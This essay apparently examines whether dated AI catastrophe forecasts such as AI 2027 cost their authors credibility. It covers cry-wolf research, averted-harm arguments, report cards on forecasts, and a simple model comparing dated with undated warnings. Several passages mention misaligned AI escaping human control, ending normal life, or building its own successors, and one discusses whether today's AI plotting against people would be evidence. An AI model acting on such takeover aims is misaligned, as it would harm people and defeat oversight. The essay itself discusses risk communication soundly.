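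But in those experiments the expert had played down something that then happened, whereas a missed AI date is a predicted event that doesn't happen. *Maintaining Credibility When Communicating Uncertainty* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark, 2017) also tested that case, with a "likely" event that failed to occur, and found that giving a number had no advantage. So someone who gives a 70% chance of an event that doesn't happen shouldn't expect the number to protect their credibility. A forecaster who said 30% is in a better position, because that meant the event probably wouldn't happen, but this only helps if listeners remember the figure.

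Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, found that sounding confident helped accurate advisers, but that confident advisers who turned out to be wrong received low credibility. When people could not find out who had been right, or could only do so at a cost, they trusted the confident adviser. Most of the public will be in that position with AI forecasts until the end of 2027, so a forecaster who sounds certain can gain influence now and lose it later if the forecast is wrong.

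### Why AI is a different case

None of these studies was about AI, and their numbers don't carry over to it. A resident of Alabama may get several tornado warnings a year and learn within the hour whether each was right, which lets them gradually adjust how much they trust the warnings. Nobody will live through enough superintelligence forecasts to do the same. One memorable predicted date could therefore matter far more than any single tornado warning, or people could forget it.

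People may doubt the forecaster after a false tornado alarm, but they still know that tornadoes are real. AI has never caused a catastrophe on the scale of the warnings, so people who lose confidence in the forecasters have no past disaster as evidence that the danger is real. This seems the best reason to fear that the cry-wolf effect will be worse for AI than for weather.

But tornado warnings come from one official service, while warnings about AI come from company executives, academics, campaigners and bloggers who disagree with each other. A listener who remembers who predicted what can stop trusting one source and keep trusting another.

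Research on AI risk messages shows that opinions can change quickly, at least for a while. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among attendees who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimates and nobody raised them.

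The survey doesn't show how a missed date affects trust, because it measured the effect of hearing a warning, and the attendees had chosen to come and were already worried. The newcomers' views changed most, which may still be relevant. People who form a view in one evening could perhaps abandon it as easily when a prediction they remember from the same period fails. To test this directly, researchers would have to survey the same people about AI researchers before and after the predicted date, and for 2027 they can't finish until the year is over.

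### False alarms and averted harm

A predicted disaster may not happen because the warning was wrong or because people acted on it. The public often mistakes the second case for a false alarm.

The usual example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored years as two digits, so they could read 2000 as 1900. Programmers had been working on the problem for over a decade by the time most people heard of it. Governments spent billions on repairs, and the United States and Russia cooperated to keep faults in their early-warning systems from starting a nuclear war by accident. On 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people concluded that the warnings had been a panic, and commentators still cite the bug to dismiss worries about AI.

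That was unfair to the programmers. But advocates can also misuse the idea of averted harm, because anyone whose prediction fails can claim that the warning prevented the harm. Engineers could check such a claim about the year-2000 bug by setting the clock forward on an unrepaired computer and seeing what broke, but nobody can test what would have happened in 2027 without a slowdown.

This could soon matter a great deal, because the November 2026 forecast applies only if there is no slowdown, and its authors are calling for one. Suppose they get it and 2027 is quiet. In the example with 1,000 forecasters, if the slowdown made the event impossible, nothing would happen for any of the 500 calibrated forecasters or 500 alarmists. The listener would learn nothing about which kind the forecaster was, and should stay at 50%.

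If a year passed without the harm a warning had predicted, supporters would probably say the warning had averted it, while critics would call it a false alarm. Neither side could prove its case from the quiet year alone. They would need to check whether and when companies had really slowed down, and whether AI had been on the predicted course until then. A token slowdown late in the year would be a poor excuse for a forecast that was already wrong by spring.

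### Have people cried wolf before?

People often dismiss warnings about AI by saying that every new technology has frightened someone, using examples that tend to be weaker than they sound. Some Victorian doctors wrongly thought the speed and shaking of trains could drive passengers mad, but they weren't predicting the end of the world. Neither were the New Yorkers who feared overhead electric wires in the 1880s, which was fairly sensible after a series of fatal accidents.

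The Large Hadron Collider is a closer match. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop it, fearing that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and overwhelmingly rejected it. But many leading AI experts are worried about AI, so an outsider can't settle the matter by asking them. These old panics show that people can be wrong about new technology, which is a reason for some doubt, but they are little evidence of whether one prediction that misses its date makes the public ignore the next warning.

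Campaigns that lasted decades are more informative on that point. Activists have warned of nuclear war since at least the 1960s, and of the worst effects of climate change since the 1990s. There has been no nuclear war and the most extreme climate predictions have not come true, yet many people still take both dangers seriously, so a movement can survive a long wait. However, nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities and scientists can measure the warming, while AI safety advocates have much less to point to. Most of the nuclear warnings also had no deadline, so no date passed that would have proved them wrong.

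Critics have often accused AI safety advocates of crying wolf. In late 2024 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the advocates' predictions because companies kept releasing new systems and the world hadn't ended. Critics who make this accusation rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. Some accuse Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, but in 2023 he expected AI to become smarter than humans within 5 to 20 years, a period that runs until 2043.

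More often, advocates proposed strict rules for AI systems that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, put models trained with as few as 10^23 operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned, although companies had already released models above that threshold. Asking for precautions against a small chance of disaster is different from predicting one, but listeners who don't make that distinction may still take the rule as a failed prediction.

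The most popular example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first declined to release it in full because it was concerned about misuse, such as misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. It released smaller versions while it studied the problem, and the full model that November. People now tell this as the story of a company that thought a clumsy text generator could destroy civilisation, but OpenAI never predicted a catastrophe or gave a date for one.

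GPT-2 is therefore poor evidence of a failed prediction. It is better evidence that caution can damage a reputation even when the warning was mild and undated, because people remember a much bigger warning than the one they got.

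## The argument for naming a date, and ways to do it

Advocates can't protect their credibility just by staying vague, as OpenAI found with GPT-2. Defenders of dated warnings say vagueness is itself harmful.

### Honesty and attention

The simplest argument for naming a date is that it is honest. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered Yudkowsky's attack on the title by saying that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that everyone else can treat the problem with appropriate urgency and they can stand corrected if nothing happens. A forecaster who privately expected superintelligence in 2027 but told the public "some time this century" out of caution would be misleading people about a danger to their lives.

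This is a good reason to tell people about short timelines, but it doesn't quite justify the title. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's forecast spread the probability over many years, and "2027" gives only the most likely one.

Honest forecasters can also collectively mislead the public, because the earliest dates get most of the publicity. One commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028* granted that early dates might deserve extra attention because they call for action now, but doubted that the extra attention they get for being catchy is anywhere near the right amount.

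Defenders count the attention as a benefit. The makers of a documentary about the scenario reported in *New Video* that the film had passed 10 million views. They also felt they had not been stating their central message directly, so they made another film about the general argument that AI could escape human control. That film is based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gives no date.

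Concrete claims attract critics as well as viewers. Kokotajlo and colleagues complained on their front page that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and planned to give thousands of dollars in prizes to the best rival scenarios. titotal could find the fault in their growth curve because they had published it. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptic answered with dated predictions too, including that AI would not substantially speed up software projects. The sceptic specifically denied the scenario's claim that by July 2027 a game of 2025 quality would take only a month to make. Anyone will soon be able to check who was right about that, but the people who follow these exchanges are a tiny share of the 10 million.

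### Do qualifiers bury the warning?

Defenders also say that a cautious warning doesn't sound urgent. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), published the day after the November forecast, discusses a long post in which the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave maybe a 20% chance that misaligned AI would end normal life within a year, for instance by leaving the reader dead or enslaved. Wennerberg complains that this threat was buried under "dry qualifiers", and argues that most people would be frantic if they believed such a thing, so a calm tone makes them doubt that the researchers mean it. The Stop AI protesters, who have chained themselves to OpenAI's gates, don't raise that doubt.

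This is one writer's impression, though a believable one. It is also a poor argument for naming dates, because Shlegeris had given both a probability and a deadline, and Wennerberg, who objected to the tone, still found the warning hard to take seriously.

Soares and Yudkowsky give no date, but they also drop most of the qualifiers. *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people notice when advocates talk up deepfakes or job losses while privately worrying about something else. Soares recalls a dinner at which people concerned about AI brought up terrorism. An elected official replied that he was much more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out, and that companies might build it within three years. The story suggests that politicians can handle blunt warnings, and perhaps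 that they think in deadlines whether or not advocates supply them.

### What testing has found so far

Putting a date on a forecast helps test it only if someone later checks the forecast against events. Ten months after the AI 2027 scenario was published, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared it with what had happened.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Reality |
|---|---|---|
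| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 meant reality was moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 meant half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 65%. A note added in July 2026 raised this to about 75%, based on newer data and a preliminary analysis.

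The result depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown as expected, so a plain average gave 75% and the median was 84%. To keep computing power from dominating, the AI Futures Project averaged the predictions within each category first and then combined the categories, which gave 58–66%. The team deserves credit for using a method that made its own forecast look worse.

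Forecasters can also convert a pace into dates. The scenario's intelligence explosion spans 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the speed, it would happen about 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for an expected slowdown in the growth of computing power and research staff, the team estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

There are several reasons to be careful with the 65% figure. The AI Futures Project graded its own forecast, and some of the scores depended on what it compared reality with. The length of coding tasks AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by one run of its original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of its published curve, which contained an error. The score for AI's help with research was low because the project decided that its starting estimate had been too high, after a METR trial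 published later than the forecast found that AI tools had slowed programmers down in early 2025. The project thought AI's usefulness had grown a lot during 2025, but only to about the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year.

Other people can grade the same scenario differently. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in autumn 2025, put reality only about a month behind. Lifland and colleagues repeated the exercise in August 2026 and got 70–90%, after dropping some older predictions. These included the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, and predictions about computing power, on which it had done well. Their biggest numerical miss was how much the public would care about AI. The scenario was also wrong that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026.

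The most serious limit is that these scores measure the speed of progress, while the warning is about danger. AI 2027 could be right about every benchmark and still be wrong about whether AI systems would turn against people. A commenter on the forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong.

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", is the best example of dates improving someone's reputation. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked it claim by claim. Kokotajlo had correctly predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents. He also put the largest training run of 2024 at around 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which was about right. He was mostly wrong about politics and culture, where he expected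 a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological versions. Astral Codex Ten found that American restrictions on chip exports and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy both came earlier than he had predicted.

But the success of that forecast doesn't show that publishing AI 2027 was low-risk. Kokotajlo published the 2021 story without its ending, so it gave no date for superintelligence that could prove wrong. He is also just one forecaster who did well, and few people remember those who published dates in 2021 and did badly. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly determine what happens with AI, which would make dates harder to get right than they were in 2021.

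A broader comparison is more favourable to people who gave early dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd checked forecasts against the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had underestimated it too. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open mathematics problem until about 2054, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd counts AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts.

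Todd made some of these forecasts himself, and says his were also mostly too slow. His conclusion also depends on the period and the measure. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had overshot on some benchmarks that year. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had registered predictions for 2025 was somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Still, Todd could make his comparison only because people had written down numbers and dates, and it suggests that those who expected fast progress were less wrong than their critics.

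### Too early or too late

titotal advised people not to make life decisions on the strength of AI 2027, and to prefer plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Defenders reply that doing nothing is also a bet. People who prepare for early AI and turn out to be wrong may lose some savings, a few years of their careers or some public standing. If they ignore it and it comes, they will have left mass unemployment or biological attacks to whatever emergency response governments can manage. There may not be a safe middle course in policy work, either. If AI is a few years away, it makes sense to go straight into politics, but with 30 years to go it would be better to build up expertise first.

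This is a strong case for acting early but a weaker one for a dated warning, because advocates who lose credibility over a failed 2028 prediction won't have it if the danger arrives in 2032. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the event is by the stated date.

Suppose a dated warning convinces 20% of an audience until the date, but only 6% after a miss, while an undated warning convinces 10% at any time. (These numbers are invented.) What matters is how many people believe the warning when the danger arrives. If p is the chance that it arrives by the date, the dated warning will on average have convinced 20p + 6(1 − p) per cent of the audience at that point. It does better than the undated one if

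20p + 6(1 − p) > 10

14p > 4

p > 2/7, or about 29%.

In general, if the dated warning convinces D before the date and M after a miss, and the undated one convinces U, then p has to exceed (U − M) / (D − M). The answer changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance needed |
|---|---|
| None | 29% |
| 8% still believe the dated warning after a miss | 17% |
| Only 2% still believe it after a miss | 44% |
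| The dated warning convinces only 12% to begin with | 67% |
| A miss also costs other advocates 2% of an equally large audience | 38% |
| Support counts double if the danger comes by the date | 17% |
| The undated warning fades to 7% after the date | 9% |

Support might count double because there would be no time to build more of it, or it might count for less if governments couldn't do anything useful so quickly. The steady 10% for the undated warning is probably too generous. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* reports that more than 30,000 people signed a letter calling for a pause in AI development, and that the public then moved on to using AI for work and planning birthday parties. People lost interest even though no deadline had passed.

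With the original numbers, the dated warning is the better choice for anyone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028, but not for Dean Valentine, who gives superintelligence about 20% by then. But when the team chose its title in 2025, Lifland's median was 2031, so by this test he may well have had reason to vote against it.

### Ways to give the warning

Advocates can publish a probability distribution over years instead of naming one year or none. This is the most honest option, and it shows how much new evidence should surprise them. Outsiders know that METR's findings in November were very unlikely under Kokotajlo's model because the team had already published its odds. But few people remember a distribution, and journalists tend to pick one year from it.

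A distribution also needs a clear definition of the event. Anthropic had predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research gave the company some credit in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and included milestones. The post then supplied its own definition and put the chance at around 6%. Milestones seem especially useful because the public can check them before the final date.

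Advocates can also tie a warning to a capability instead of a year. Lifland and colleagues warn that companies are not on track to align a Superhuman AI Researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous. That warning would apply equally if such a system arrived in 2035, and governments could decide in advance how to respond. But companies may dispute whether they have reached the threshold, and a politician with an election next year has little reason to plan for an event with no date.

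Forecasters can also revise their dates in public. Kokotajlo and colleagues plan to do so every quarter, and opened their April update by reminding readers that they had promised to move their dates earlier as well as later. This is much better than defending an old date, but a forecaster who postpones the date shortly before every deadline never has to admit a miss. Continuing to score the original forecast, as the team has done with AI 2027, avoids this problem.

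Bets are harder to back out of. When someone gave AGI a 25% chance by 2027, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten challenged them to risk $1,000 to win $3,000. Those odds are fair at 25%, since a quarter of $3,000 equals three quarters of $1,000, so anyone who thinks the chance is higher should accept. Betting shows that people mean what they say, though it gives the public little guidance on what to do. A bet can also test the wrong thing. The commenter expected AGI to mean a collapse in office employment by the end of 2027, but employers could take years to replace people with an AI that was already good enough. Someone who bets on human extinction can collect only if the other side pays in advance.

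In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, the LessWrong user Valentine (not Dean Valentine) proposes that people who warn of AI doom should stop and seriously reconsider their focus on it if the world in January 2028 feels basically as it did in mid-2025. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if it falls to a set price. Investors give the order in advance because they may not think clearly once they are losing money. Valentine suspects that some of the fear comes from old emotional wounds, in which case the people who feel it will find new reasons to stay afraid whatever happens.

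Agreeing on a test beforehand is a good idea, but the details are hard. Valentine couldn't say precisely what "basically like it does today" meant, and foresaw that people might explain a quiet 2028 by saying the scenario had gone viral and changed the outcome. AI has since solved famous mathematical problems, so the condition, read literally, probably won't be met. Commenters also objected that 2028 was too early to test most forecasts. One suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, because by then companies would have found it much harder to keep adding computing power. It would be more sensible for each forecaster to set a review date that fits their own forecast and write down what they expect to see by then.

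Soares and Yudkowsky reject dates altogether. Their *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* page "When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?" distinguishes "easy calls and hard calls", and puts the timing of dangerous AI among the hard ones. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the American government about nuclear weapons, but he couldn't have told it that the first test was six years away. They also point to the forecasting site Metaculus, where the community's date for general AI moved from 2049 to 2037 in a single year, so a warning tied to either forecast would have aged badly.

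An undated warning is hard to test. In *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, S.K. reposts an essay by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu with replies. Their essay calls the theory in Soares and Yudkowsky's book "functionally unfalsifiable" if it only makes predictions about future superintelligence. Today's AI rarely seems to plot against people, which they take as evidence against the theory. S.K. replies that no current model could survive on its own or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. That may be true, but it means that good behaviour now can't count against the theory. Adding a year to the book's title wouldn't solve this. The critics want predictions about the systems that exist before superintelligence, and Soares and Yudkowsky could make those without saying when superintelligence will come.

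The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes what the team thinks governments should do. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls it a wish list. In the story, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act together to delay it until 2040. Someone who sees only the titles *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* could easily conclude that the team has postponed its forecast by 13 years.
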